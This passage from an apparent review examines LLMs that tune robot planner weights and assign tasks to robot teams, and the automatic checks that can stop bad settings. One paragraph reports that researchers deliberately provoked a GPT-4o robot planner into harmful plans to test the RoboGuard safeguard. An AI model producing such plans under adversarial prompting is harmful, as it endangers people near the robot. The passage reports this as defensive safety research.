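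The yes-or-no judgement of whether the car is obeying improved too. The 3B model was right in 86.8% of 1,600 cases, and GPT-4o in 92.5%. Accuracy is a weak measure here, and a fair reading of these scores requires knowing how often a program that always answered "no" would be right. The test pairs eight commands with 200 driving records, 25 for each of eight driving styles. If each style satisfied only its own command, that program would be right 87.5% of the time. The true figure is lower because some styles satisfy more than one command. For example, a car on the racing line is also driving forwards.

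The program could not read the settings in some answers, three from the untrained 1.5B model and one from the 3B model that had learned only from examples. The fully trained versions had no such failures in their 20 runs. Boyle and colleagues counted these failures separately and left them out of the averages, so the averages overstate how well the affected models did. On the physical car, the 3B model took about 8.3 seconds to answer. A car moving at 2 metres per second travels about 17 metres in that time.

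In *Before Parc Fermé*, Benfenati, Azimi and colleagues (2026) tried to make the system lighter by pruning it, or removing the parts of the network that seem to contribute least. They tested each configuration with 1,576 prompts in simulation, so chance affects their scores much less than it affected the earlier ones. The best method removed parts gradually while the model was still learning, first from examples and then from laps. With 45% of the decision module removed, this method scored 17 points higher than pruning a finished model, and 11.4 points higher than pruning a finished model and then retraining it.

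The parameter module was more sensitive to cuts than the decision module. Removing 30% of the decision module and 10% of the parameter module lowered the system's score by less than 5%, but removing 30% of both reduced the average improvement to the mid-forties. An engineer short of computing power should therefore cut the decision module, which judges the situation, before the parameter module, which chooses the numbers.

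Pruning the parameter module by 20% also doubled its response time, from 4.1 to 8.2 seconds. A smaller model produces each word faster, but this one wrote longer answers, which the training had not penalised. Benfenati and colleagues suggest asking for only the parameters that need to change. Their score uses the same four driving errors as RobotxR1, so the large number of prompts makes the performance figures more reliable but adds no evidence on collisions.

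### A wheelchair and a rival without language

Without a request to follow, an LLM has to infer suitable settings from the scene alone. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Tune Like an Expert*, report that models asked to do this tend to return values close to the planner's published defaults, whatever the scene, so their system, LE-Nav, does not let the language model choose the values.

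A multimodal model, which reads images as well as text, rates the view from a motorised wheelchair's camera on whether pedestrians are present, how crowded the space is, which way people are moving, how near they are, and how difficult the surroundings are. The language model could not judge distance reliably, so a conventional vision program helps with that rating. A second, much smaller network turns the ratings into nine planner settings, including speed and acceleration limits and several weights. It learned from recordings of experts adjusting the settings by hand while the real wheelchair drove, with 44 recordings for one planner and 47 for another. On recordings kept back for testing, its settings differed from the experts' by less than 10% on average.

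Wang and colleagues then drove the wheelchair through five real scenes, three times with each method. They tested two standard planners, TEB and DWA, each with a cautious and a bold set of fixed parameters. They also tested DADWA, a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation to adjust DWA's weights without using language. A run counted as failed if the wheelchair collided or ran out of time.

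| Method | Failed runs out of 15 | Sum of average times in the five scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TEB, bold fixed settings | 7 | – |
| TEB, cautious fixed settings | 0 | 230 s |
| TEB with LE-Nav | 0 | 177 s |
| DWA, bold fixed settings | 2 | 148 s |
| DWA, cautious fixed settings | 0 | 302 s |
| DWA with LE-Nav | 1 | 175 s |
| DWA with DADWA | 6 | – |

The times cover successful runs only, and two methods have no total because they failed every run in at least one scene.

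LE-Nav's clearest benefit is speed at a similar level of reliability. With TEB, it was 23% faster than the cautious fixed settings, and neither failed. It was not generally safer. With LE-Nav, the wheelchair spent slightly more time less than two seconds from a possible collision than it did with the cautious settings in four of the five scenes. In the most crowded scene, DWA failed once in three runs with LE-Nav and never with the cautious settings.

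Among these studies, only the comparison with DADWA tests a system with a language model against an adaptive tuner without one on the same tasks. LE-Nav did better overall, but five of DADWA's six failures came from two scenes with narrow passages. In the two scenes where both always succeeded, they were about equally fast. Both took 13.9 seconds in one, while in the other LE-Nav took 28.0 seconds and DADWA took 29.8. In the crowded scene, each failed once. DADWA's successful runs there were much faster, but LE-Nav spent less time close to a collision.

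The language model may have had little to do with the difference between LE-Nav and DADWA. Wang and colleagues attribute DADWA's trouble at a narrow gate to the wheelchair's weight and to differences between simulated and real speed control. LE-Nav, unlike DADWA, had learned from the real wheelchair. To isolate the language model's contribution, the researchers would have to train the same small network on plain measurements, such as the number of pedestrians and the distance to the nearest one, and compare its driving with LE-Nav's.

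In a blind study with ten groups of participants, riders and pedestrians rated LE-Nav above DADWA on all five questions, including how safe they felt. This result has the same confound, because the experts who supplied LE-Nav's training data had tuned the wheelchair for people's comfort.

### What language adds to a numerical tuner

HPTune and the learned weight-varying MPC controllers of 2026 also adjust a planner during operation, but without language. None of the LLM studies described here compares its system with them. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2021 weight-varying controller for vehicles but compare their own system only with fixed default settings. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues compare requests with one another. We cannot tell from the published scores which kind of tuner is better, because each score depends on its own vehicle, track and baseline. Even on the same racing-car system,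 GPT-4o's score rose from 46.3% in the first paper to 58.5% in the second, which used a different test set-up.

A numerical tuner has a natural advantage when engineers can measure the goal. RobotxR1's reward is a single number per lap, and an ordinary search program could use that number to improve the eleven settings without a language model. Boyle and colleagues did not try this. If such a search did as well on "hold 1.25 metres per second", the LLM's only contribution to that task would be a convenient way to state it.

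As with the drone team's formula, the reason to use an LLM is that it can handle requests that exist only in words. RobotxR1 did not need a new search for each reworded instruction, or for a compound instruction to drive smoothly at 2 metres per second. With a numerical tuner, someone would first have to define smoothness, choose a target speed and decide how much each matters. The LLM does this in a few seconds, although its response to "Drive carefully" shows that its definition may differ from the speaker's.

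The two kinds of tuner can also work together. An LLM could turn a remark into a measurable target, such as a minimum distance of 1.5 metres, and a numerical tuner could find the weights that achieve it. A person can check a distance in metres more easily than a rating of 7, and the tuner can measure whether the robot keeps that distance. LE-Nav already has a similar split, in which the language model describes the scene and the small network chooses the numbers.

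### From one vehicle to a team

Several of these lessons apply to robot teams with little change. Dividing ratings by their average has the same side effects for ten robots as for one. Answers that take five to eight seconds and false descriptions are equally problematic, the first because they arrive too late and the second because they are dangerous. A team planner that lets an LLM shrink the safety margins would lose the same protection as the racing car.

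The success rates carry over less well to robot teams. The racing car drove alone, and the merging car met traffic that followed the same speed profile in every run. In a team, every robot may use the same weights, so a single misreading by the LLM changes how they all behave. Separate weights avoid this, but the LLM then has more ratings to get right. With six per robot, a team of four needs 24. A supervisor's request to be careful may also concern only one robot, and single-vehicle tests don't show whether an LLM would pick the right one.

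Few measured results exist for teams, and the drone flights described earlier are still the closest match. A 2026 survey of multi-robot networks adds a more restricted demonstration, in which the LLM chooses between speed-oriented and safety-oriented planning and sets priority weights, but only from a fixed list of permitted settings. With ten permitted settings, engineers could simulate all 90 possible switches from one to another before the robots start, whereas six ratings from 1 to 10 allow a million combinations, far more than anyone can try. The LLM could still choose speed when the situation calls for safety, as happened with the merging car, but the engineers would already know how the team behaves under that choice.

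## Should a language model assign the tasks?

Engineers can check a task assignment more thoroughly than a planner weight. No formula gives the right weight on safety, but once each robot has a score for each task, a conventional algorithm can find the assignment with the best total score and prove that no other assignment has a better one.

### What a solver can guarantee

In the basic assignment problem, *n* robots share *n* tasks, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the cost of robot *i* doing task *j*, for example in minutes of travel. If *x*ᵢⱼ is the entry for that pair in the assignment table, the solver minimises

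Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

on condition that every robot gets exactly one task and every task exactly one robot. Ten robots already allow 3,628,800 assignments. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the cheapest without trying them all, and its running time grows only with about the cube of the number of robots.

The smallest interesting case has two robots:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
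|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 9 |
| Robot B | 9 | 1 |

If robot A does task 1 and robot B does task 2, the total is 2, where lower is better. If they swap, it is 18. Both assignments would pass the drone system's check of capacity and coverage, although the second total is nine times the first.

The Hungarian method starts by subtracting the smallest number in each row from that row, which leaves [[0, 8], [8, 0]]. Every assignment uses one entry per row, so every total falls by 2 and the ranking stays the same. The first assignment now totals 0, and since no entry is negative, no assignment can have a lower total. Larger tables need more rounds of subtraction, but the proof has the same form.

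The guarantee covers only what the table contains. *Very Large-scale Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Challenging Environments via Robot Redistribution* (2025) points out that the Hungarian method ignores conflicts between robots while they carry out their tasks. Two robots may therefore block each other in a corridor even when the assignment is optimal. Methods that choose assignments and routes together avoid this problem but need too much computation for hundreds of robots.

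The problem also becomes much harder when each robot needs a sequence of tasks. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025), an exact solver took 4 to 33 seconds to find the provably best plan for 9 and 12 tasks. A fast approximate method took under 0.1 seconds on these cases, but its routes were 24% and 17% longer than the best. With 15 or more tasks, the exact solver reached its 600-second limit without proving that its plan was the best. It still gave an upper bound of between 6% and 22% on how far its plan could be from the optimum, whereas an LLM that writes an assignment provides no such bound.

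### Two ways to use the language model

In the first design, the LLM writes the assignment itself, as the task LLM does for the drones. *A Hierarchical LLM-Based Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Orchestration in High-Risk Energy Facility* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in a simulated power plant. The LLM splits a maintenance command into subtasks and assigns each to a suitable machine, such as a vehicle or a two-armed robot. The best model planned 91.7% of commands successfully, but only 73.3% of those requiring long sequences of steps. The planning success rate does not measure whether a different division of the work would have been more efficient.

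In the second design, the LLM describes the problem and a solver assigns the tasks. The LLM may list the tasks, specify which must come first, estimate costs or rate how well each robot suits each task. *RobotFleet* (2025) presents a framework with both designs. Either an LLM assigns the tasks, or a solver assigns them to robots with the required capabilities so that the busiest robot has as few tasks as possible.

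The two-robot table shows how the second design uses information that is available only in words. Suppose a supervisor reports that robot A's gripper slips on the load in task 1, and the LLM raises robot A's cost for that task from 1 to 20. The original assignment now has a total cost of 21, compared with 18 if the robots swap tasks, so the solver swaps them. The LLM only has to judge how serious the fault is, and the solver chooses the assignment.

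This design also limits the damage from small errors in the cost table. If every entry is wrong by at most ε, the total for any assignment is wrong by at most *n*ε, so the solver's choice costs at most 2*n*ε more than the true best. With the original table, the solver would choose the assignment costing 18 only if at least one entry was wrong by 4 or more. An LLM that writes the assignment directly can add the same 16 to the total cost with one wrong answer. The limit applies only to errors in costs, however. If the LLM leaves out a task or a prerequisite, the solver will plan without it.

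### FLEET step by step

Rivera, Byrd and colleagues (2025), in *FLEET*, built a system of the second kind. In one hardware trial, it directed two four-legged robots, one with a thermal camera and one with a colour camera. They had to inspect a heat pad under a traffic cone and a bucket of ice, each both thermally and visually, with only one robot at a site at a time. The system works in five steps:

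1. The LLM turns the instruction into a list of tasks, with an estimated duration and any prerequisites for each one.
2. In response to a second prompt, the LLM rates each robot's fitness *f* for each task. A program rescales the ratings for each task so that they run from 0 for the least suitable robot to 1 for the most suitable.
3. The program converts each rating into a cost, 1/(1 + γ*f*), and can add a charge for travel. With γ = 1, the most suitable robot costs 0.5 and the least suitable costs 1.
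4. A solver chooses a robot and a start time for every task. It minimises a weighted sum of the time when the last task ends, the times when the individual robots finish, and the costs from step 3. Hard constraints ensure that every task has one robot with the listed capabilities, that prerequisites come first, and that no robot does two tasks at once.
5. The robots carry out the schedule. A delay, a contradiction between sensors or a new obstacle makes the LLM rate the affected tasks again, and the solver revises the current schedule.

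Even in this small trial, where the robots start affects how long the job takes. If each inspection takes one minute and travel takes no time, robots that start at different sites finish in two minutes. If both start at the cone, one has to wait, and the job takes three minutes.

When there are only two robots, the rescaling in step 2 preserves which one is rated higher but discards the size of the difference. Ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 become 1 and 0, and so do ratings of 0.9 and 0.1. The solver may therefore delay the whole team to give a task to a robot that is only slightly better suited to it.

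Rivera and colleagues tested two-robot teams on PARTNR, a simulated benchmark of household instructions. The table gives the share of instructions that each system completed:

| System | Who assigns | Any order | Different abilities | Required order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEET | Solver, with LLM ratings | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| FLEET with auction | Bidding, with LLM ratings | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
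| FLEET without ratings | Solver alone | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| SMART-LLM | LLM | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| PARTNR baseline | No central planner | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

FLEET assigns tasks with a solver, while SMART-LLM has its LLM assign them. Both do far better than the baseline, so FLEET's gain over the baseline does not show that a solver assigns tasks better than an LLM. FLEET leads SMART-LLM by only 0.02 on average and trails it when the order matters, which is where a scheduler should help most. The table gives no margins of error, and the 0.02 gap could easily be chance.

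The ratings contribute more than the choice of algorithm. Without them, success on tasks that need different abilities falls from 0.67 to 0.27, even though the solver was already supposed to exclude incapable robots. The capability lists probably missed distinctions that the LLM could infer from the robots' descriptions. The benchmark also counts only completed instructions, whereas a solver's main advantage should be shorter missions. Rivera and colleagues report shorter missions in the hardware trials but give no figures.

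### A larger gap on a harder team

A solver's advantage looks greater in an earlier system, *LiP-LLM* (Obata, Aoki and colleagues, 2024). An LLM chooses skills from a fixed list and states which depend on which. At each step, a solver assigns the skills whose prerequisites are complete, preferring robot arms that are close to the object. Because it considers only these skills, it cannot reserve a robot for an important task that comes next.

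In simulations with five robots in two rooms and objects that had to be moved between the rooms, LiP-LLM succeeded in 31% of trials, SMART-LLM in 4%, and RoCo, in which the robots' LLMs negotiate in a dialogue, in none. The other two systems often gave a robot objects it could not grip, which LiP-LLM never did. This is better evidence for the solver than FLEET's average, because a hard constraint directly prevents such assignments.

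The paper's headline gap of 0.82 is less relevant because it comes from instructions that renamed the objects, such as "box" for "block", and assigning tasks does not require matching names. LiP-LLM succeeded in 93% of these trials and SMART-LLM in 11%, and choosing from a fixed list of skills probably explains most of that gap. LiP-LLM also used an older language model than its rivals, which used GPT-4. However, LiP-LLM failed in more than two thirds of the hardest trials. Obata and colleagues found almost no errors in the assignments, so nearly all of the failures must have come from the skills and dependencies that the LLM supplied.

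### The construction benchmark

Kaitha and Yu (2025), in *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation*, compared an LLM that writes the assignments with traditional algorithms. Three robots share 36 tasks, and a table gives each robot's chance of success:

| | Careful work | Dexterous work | Heavy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light robot | 90% | 80% | 50% |
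| Medium robot | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Heavy robot | 50% | 40% | 90% |

For a task that needs several of these qualities, a program averages the percentages. The prompt gives the LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, each robot's average, the number of tasks it already has, and an instruction to use judgement instead of formulas. During the mission, the emphasis shifts from success towards sharing the work equally. Despite the construction setting, the tasks are general actions such as picking up, slicing and pouring.

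The LLM reached a success rate of 76%, compared with 73% for Q-learning and 77% for a deep Q-network, two methods that learn by trial and error. Near the end of their results, Kaitha and Yu also report 77% for brute force, 81% for a greedy rule and 95% for dynamic programming. They conclude that LLMs can match optimisation algorithms, but they left the last three methods out of the charts, saying they do not model uncertainty. That is a weak reason, because the percentages in the table already express the uncertainty.

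The three extra figures are also unreliable evidence. No entry in the table exceeds 90%, so no assignment can have an expected success rate of 95%. Brute force tries every option, so it cannot do worse than a greedy rule when both have the same goal. The methods probably had different goals or measures, and the 19-point lead of dynamic programming over the LLM may not be real.

The task suits traditional algorithms, since everything relevant is already a number and understanding language doesn't help. If only success counts, a program can pick the robot with the highest percentage for each task. Kaitha and Yu describe the Hungarian method as limited to one-to-one assignments, but it can also split the tasks equally. Listing each robot's row 12 times gives a table of 36 rows and 36 columns, and the method then minimises the sum of the failure probabilities. A computer solves a table of that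 size in a fraction of a second, while the LLM took 149 seconds for its 36 decisions. The comparison in the charts, however, favours the LLM, because both competing methods had to learn a policy for a problem that needs no learning.

It is hard to judge an assignment by its appearance, as one early result shows. Without guidance on strategy, the LLM gave the medium robot no tasks, and Kaitha and Yu treated this as a fault. But the medium robot is never better than both of the others, even on tasks that need several qualities, so leaving it idle did not lower expected success. When they asked for a balance between success and workload, success fell from 75.7% to 69.8%. That drop may be acceptable if it spares the other robots, but the engineers have to decide.

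A fairer test of an LLM would include information that the table lacks, such as a note that the floor is too soft for the heavy robot. The test could then compare an LLM that assigns the tasks with one that only corrects the percentages before a solver assigns them.

### Changing the plan while robots work

In *OSDAG* (Nguyen Canh, Tran Viet and colleagues, 2026), the LLM lists the tasks and their dependencies and assigns the tasks to robots once, before the robots start. A simple program then decides only when each task begins. Whenever a robot becomes free, it starts the first task on its list whose prerequisites are complete, even if an earlier one is still waiting for another robot.

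In five simulated table-top jobs, with ten trials each, planning took the LLM 9 to 14 seconds and RoCo's dialogue 64 to 206 seconds. Flexible timing shortened one job from 22.7 to 15.2 seconds and another from 41.6 to 26.0. It made no difference in the other three, where the robots rarely had to wait for one another. When the dependencies were removed from the LLM's output, every trial failed because robots reached for the same object or acted in the wrong order.

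The assignment is checked to confirm that each robot can reach and perform its tasks, but not that the tasks are divided efficiently. OSDAG can therefore carry out a poor division of labour, even if its execution is efficient. The assignment also stays fixed, so a robot that breaks down keeps its tasks until the LLM writes a new plan.

Other systems allow changes during the mission but check each one first. In *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), any module can propose a change, such as moving a task from one robot to another. (A different Tang led the work on the warehouse planner.) A program checks six things: prerequisites, capabilities, energy reserves, timing, shared resources such as workstations, and whether the change interferes with protected work. The program updates the mission only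 if a proposal passes all six checks, and makes the whole update at once so that no robot acts on a half-changed plan. If several proposals pass, it picks the one with the lowest cost. If none passes, the robots continue with their existing commitments.

For the two-robot table, this gate would accept the assignment with cost 2 if both were proposed. If the LLM proposed only the one with cost 18, the gate would accept that. The paper's proof covers only the conditions that the program checks, and only if the program's records of the robots and their surroundings are not too optimistic.

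In a simulated factory with 12 robots and 72 tasks, the full system made no invalid commitments in five runs, while a reproduction of LiP-LLM's assignment method made about 133 per run. In a construction scenario with 12 robots and about 200 tasks, removing the gate led to about 27 invalid commitments per run. The full system's zero is partly built in, because the gate blocks the same kinds of fault that are counted. The paper also names no language model among the sources of proposals it tested, so the results don't show how often an LLM's proposals would pass the gate. Checking also takes time. In the construction scenario, the full system used 45 seconds of computing per mission, and the simpler methods used less than one.

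### Risks of reassigning robots

**Switching targets.** A robot can waste a mission travelling between tasks even when every assignment is valid. Suppose a drone hovers midway between two targets that are 60 metres apart and flies at 1 metre per second. If the LLM changes the drone's target every 20 seconds, the drone keeps flying 20 metres towards one target and 20 metres back, and never reaches either.

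Engineers can prevent this by adding a switching penalty to every entry in the solver's cost table except those of the current assignment. A new assignment then has to improve on the current one by more than the added penalties. The closest measurement comes from Tang and colleagues, who counted how often a change disrupted work that should have stayed in place. A version of their system that replanned the whole mission after each disturbance caused about 42 such disruptions per run in the factory scenario and 155 in the construction scenario. The full system changed only the tasks connected to the disturbance and caused none.

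A target can go unwatched during a handover even when the assignment table covers every target. If drone A leaves as soon as the new assignment arrives, and drone B needs 30 seconds to reach the target, the target goes unwatched for those 30 seconds. The first robot should therefore keep its task until the second confirms that it has taken over.

Tang and colleagues measured abandoned tasks, which occur in their simulation when a blocked task leaves later ones without their prerequisites. In the construction scenario, the system abandoned about 43 tasks per run when it could reassign robots but not repair the plan's structure, and none when it could also make that repair. Physical handovers can also fail. When Kaitha and Yu reproduced SMART-LLM, the first robot kept hold of an object that the second one needed, so jobs with a handover could not finish.

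An assignment that could send a robot into danger implies a penalty for losing it, even if nobody has stated one. Suppose robot A can reach a task in 2 minutes through a danger zone, with a 10% chance of being lost, while robot B needs 6 minutes by a safe route. If losing a robot counts as 20 minutes, A's expected score is 2 + 0.1 · 20 = 4 minutes, which is lower than B's 6, so the solver sends A. The solver switches to B once the loss counts as more than 40 minutes. At 100 minutes, for example, A's score is 12.

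In the second design, engineers can set how heavily danger to a robot counts against completing a task, and leave the LLM to estimate only the danger. When the LLM writes the assignment, that weighting is implicit in its answer. The construction prompt forbids assignments that create safety risks but doesn't define how much risk is too much. The tests of FLEET, LiP-LLM, OSDAG and the construction system did not measure how readily the LLM would sacrifice a robot. The energy check in Tang and colleagues' system protects robots only from running out of power on the way.

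**Spreading one error through the team.** Each task goes to one robot, so a mistake about one robot can change the assignments of all the others. Suppose ten robots are arranged in a ring, and each can do only its own task, at a cost of 1, or the next robot's, at a cost of 1.1. The best total is 10, with every robot doing its own task. If the LLM overstates one robot's cost for its own task as 2.5, that total appears to be 11.5, so the solver moves every robot to the next task for a total of 11. The team's true cost rises by only 10%, plus the cost of switching. None of the tests described here deliberately corrupted one cost to see how many robots would change tasks, although this would be easy to do in simulation.

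An error in the list of tasks can do more harm, because it changes the job. In Kaitha and Yu's reproduction of SMART-LLM, GPT-4 sometimes copied objects from the examples in its prompt. When asked to throw away a spatula, it planned with the objects from an example about putting eggs in the fridge. A solver could find the optimal assignment for that list, but no robot would pick up the spatula.

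## Which automatic checks can stop a bad setting?

In the earlier example of a drone on a straight line, the vehicle is at 10 metres and the danger zone begins at 6 metres. With a zone weight *w*₃ of 10, raising the tracking weight *w*₁ from 1 to 10 moves the drone from the edge of the zone to 9.5 metres. A program can try to stop this setting when the LLM's answer arrives, before the planner uses it, or just before a command reaches the motors. Later checks are generally stronger because they test the drone's movement instead of the LLM's numbers, but they need more information about the surroundings.

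### Format and range

Format and range tests like those in the drone-tracking system take almost no time and catch unreadable or absurd answers, but they do not stop a *w*₁ of 10 if the permitted range is 1 to 10.

Drone shows provide some evidence of how often answers fail such tests. In *SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 designed flights to music. A program checked each design for missing positions, unknown movements and parameters that break physical limits, and reported any faults to the LLM so that it could try again. Two forms of answer were tested, with 15 shows for each swarm size. When the LLM listed coordinates for every drone, about half of the shows were usable for 10 drones and fewer than 20% for 50 drones, falling eventually to none as swarms grew. When it chose from 12 ready-made movements, such as a spiral or a wave, about 85% were usable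 for small swarms and about 65% for swarms of up to 200. Up to two rounds of correction raised these rates to 85–100%.

A show counted as usable if the program could read it and it never sent two drones to the same place at once. The drones could still collide on the way, so these percentages are little evidence of safety. They do show that an LLM makes fewer formal errors when it has less to write. The drone-tracking system's perfect score is consistent with this, since its action LLM returns only four numbers.

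### Limits on ratios and sudden changes

A limit on the ratio between the weights stops the bad setting if a program requires *w*₃ to be at least 8 times *w*₁, the threshold found earlier. That threshold rises as the vehicle goes deeper into the zone, so engineers have to set the limit for the worst case. A limit that strict also rules out a short flight through the zone that the mission might justify.

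Limiting how fast the weights can change delays an error but doesn't prevent it. Suppose each weight may change by at most a factor of 1.5 per update. The LLM's first update can then raise *w*₁ only to 1.5, which takes the drone 0.67 metres into the zone instead of 3.5. If the LLM keeps returning 10, *w*₁ reaches 10 at the sixth update, 25 seconds after the first. Other checks or a supervisor can use that time to respond. But the limit delays good answers just as long, and a drone that has lost its camera may need a much higher zone weight immediately. The limit should therefore apply only to changes that let the team take more risk.

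Small changes to the weights also help with stability. In the earlier dwell-time example, new weights could raise the planner's total cost tenfold, so changes had to be about 22 steps apart on average. If a change can raise the total by at most half, the same formula gives ln(1.5)/0.105, or about 4 steps. Suddenly returning to cautious weights would still require the longer wait.

The case for both limits rests on arithmetic here, because Wu and colleagues do not report using either of them on their drones.

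### Keeping the last accepted setting

When a check rejects an answer, the planner can keep the last accepted setting, as in Du and Chan's model. That setting may also be unsafe. For example, if a *w*₁ of 10 has passed a range test and the connection to the LLM then fails, the drone stays at 9.5 metres until the connection returns.

Du and Chan suggest two standard models of failed calls, one with independent failures and one in which failures can cluster. The choice affects how many failures in a row engineers should expect. Suppose the system calls the LLM every five seconds and 10% of the calls fail. If failures are independent, three or more in a row occur about once every hour and a half, but a one-minute network outage makes 12 calls in a row fail. Engineers can let old settings expire, so that the planner switches to cautious weights after, say, 15 seconds without a valid answer.

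A program can also reject an answer when the LLM is too uncertain. Du and Chan point to conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to work out when a model should defer instead of deciding. The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble those past cases, and unforeseen hazards, which are the main reason to use an LLM, may not resemble them.

### A catalogue of tested weights

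Engineers can also restrict the model to a catalogue of checked settings so that it can't invent numbers. Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, used an automatic search to build a catalogue of weight sets for a simulated Volkswagen T7 following a racing line. Each set contains five weights and two penalties for violating soft constraints. The search scored the sets on largest sideways deviation and on speed error. A set could enter the catalogue only if the vehicle respected the planner's constraints and never strayed too far from the line. The search scored straights and curves separately and excluded any set that failed on either.

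The final catalogue has 26 sets, of which 11 suit straights, 11 suit curves and four are compromises. Every 1.6 seconds, a neural network trained by trial and error picks a set based on the vehicle's state and the planned path for the next three seconds. No language model is involved. The trained network balanced the two errors better than any single set, even on a track that was not used in the search or in training.

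Before any training, the network drove about as well as a planner with weights tuned by an expert. Zarrouki and colleagues take this as proof that the approach is safe. An untrained network chooses without any understanding of the road, so a vehicle that copes with its choices may also cope with those of an LLM that misreads the situation. However, the untrained network used only part of the catalogue, so a random choice from all 26 sets would have been a harder test.

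The search also kept each set fixed during its test, but two sets that are stable alone can fail when the system alternates between them. The catalogue allows 650 switches from one set to another. Simulating each switch for 110 seconds, the length of the researchers' test runs, would take about 20 hours of simulated driving. Engineers could easily do that before deployment, but it would leave longer sequences of switches untested.

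A catalogue would exclude the drone's bad setting if the tests had included a vehicle inside a danger zone. It would not stop the LLM from choosing a permitted set at the wrong time. The tests also stop being reliable when the robot changes, for example when it picks up a heavy load. Zarrouki and colleagues note that a new vehicle model requires new weights.

### Simulating a setting before use

A simulation that starts from the robots' current state can catch a setting that is wrong only at that moment. The program copies that state, runs the planner with the proposed weights for a few simulated seconds, and accepts the weights only if the simulated robots stay out of danger. In the example, the simulated drone flies to 9.5 metres, so the program rejects the setting even if nobody has worked out the right ratio.

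Simulating new weights before using them might add only a small delay. At the solver speed in Wu and colleagues' flights, simulating the 50 steps between two weight updates would take about 0.17 seconds of solver time, much less than the LLM takes to answer. Repeating the simulation with the old weights would show whether the new ones are better.

Schuck and colleagues computed each real show in full before take-off, and users could preview it in a simulator and ask for changes. Shows suit this method unusually well because the drones need not respond to unexpected events. A tracking team has to predict how the vehicles will move, and a wrong prediction can make a bad setting look safe. In the earlier test where a simulated car crashed while merging, a preview from the car's true position would probably have shown the crash, because the simulator already contained the driver who refused to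 give way. On a real road, the program would first have to predict that refusal. A preview also cannot show hazards that are missing from the simulator.

### Rules about the order of events

Some plans are dangerous only because of the order of their steps. A temporal-logic monitor checks rules about time, such as "never enter this area" or "do not leave until a teammate has arrived". Suppose a drone may not enter a jammed area until a teammate confirms that it has taken over the drone's target. The monitor starts in the "waiting" state and moves to "cleared" when the teammate confirms. If the drone enters while the monitor is still in "waiting", the monitor moves to "violated" and stays there. The monitor therefore rejects a plan in which the drone enters before the teammate confirms, but accepts the same actions in the reverse order.

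A similar rule could cover planner weights. The monitor could block any reduction of the zone weight from the moment a drone loses its camera until it recovers. A range test cannot enforce this, because whether a given weight is dangerous depends on when it is used.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard, a monitor that checks a robot's plans against safety rules. Engineers first write general rules in plain words, such as a rule against harming people. While the robot works, an LLM that never sees the user's instructions uses a map of the surroundings to turn these into precise rules, such as one forbidding the robot to enter a particular region. A program then checks the planner's proposal step by step and replaces it with a compliant plan if it breaks a rule.

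In research tests, compromised models or inputs have produced harmful robot plans. Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against this worst case in simulation and on a wheeled robot, using a GPT-4o-based planner. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%, without making it worse at safe tasks. The 92.3% is so high because the researchers deliberately provoked the planner, so it does not measure how often an ordinary planner fails.

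The paper also proves that the robot always receives a plan that satisfies the precise rules. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not show that the LLM wrote the right rules. Since the program enforces the rules exactly, the remaining unsafe plans presumably came from rules that were missing or wrong. The rules cover actions such as going to a region, not how fast the robot drives or how closely it passes a person on the way.

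### A second language model as judge

When engineers have no precise rules to enforce, another LLM can judge the plan. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes such a checker for household robots. In a long plan, harm can arise from several steps that are far apart and each look ordinary. PROTEA therefore drops irrelevant objects from the description of the home and judges one step at a time. After each harmless step, an LLM updates a record of what has changed. The robot stops at the first step the judge labels harmful.

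Altaweel and colleagues built a dataset from 750 everyday plans and harmful variants of them, and used six models as judges. They also tested a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole plan and the full description of the home at once. With this method, at least 90% of the plans each model flagged were harmful. The models differed much more in how many harmful plans they caught. GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini and GPT-OSS-120B caught more, while LLaMA 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4 missed a large share. These figures are for the simpler method, which lacks the shorter description and running record that the researchers added to catch harm spread over many steps.

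False alarms would also be a bigger problem in everyday use, where harmful plans are much rarer than in the dataset. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If half of all plans are harmful, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if one plan in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The full PROTEA method is also slow, because it can need two LLM calls for every step. At one second per call, checking a 30-step plan can take about a minute, which is acceptable before a mission but too slow for weights that change every five seconds.

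*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFER, a system in which the second LLM has an advisory role. It comments on the plan, and the planning LLM then revises it. On 40 simulated tasks for one to three types of robot, SAFER reduced safety violations by 47% with GPT-4o and by 77.5% with DeepSeek-r1. Both figures use GPT-4o without SAFER as the baseline, so the second includes the benefit of a stronger model. The plans still contained about 18 violations per task with GPT-4o and about 8 with DeepSeek-r1. An LLM counted the violations using a list of 15 risks, so the figures show that one language model found fewer faults in another's plans, not that there were fewer accidents.

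### How a safety filter works

A safety filter sits between the planner and the motors and changes only unsafe commands, so it can protect the robot whether the error came from an LLM, the planner or an engineer.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive inside the safe area, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the drone on the line, *h* = 6 − *x*. The filter lets *h* shrink only in proportion to its current value:

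rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*.

When the drone flies towards the zone at speed *u*, *h* shrinks at the rate *u*, so the condition becomes

*u* ≤ γ(6 − *x*).

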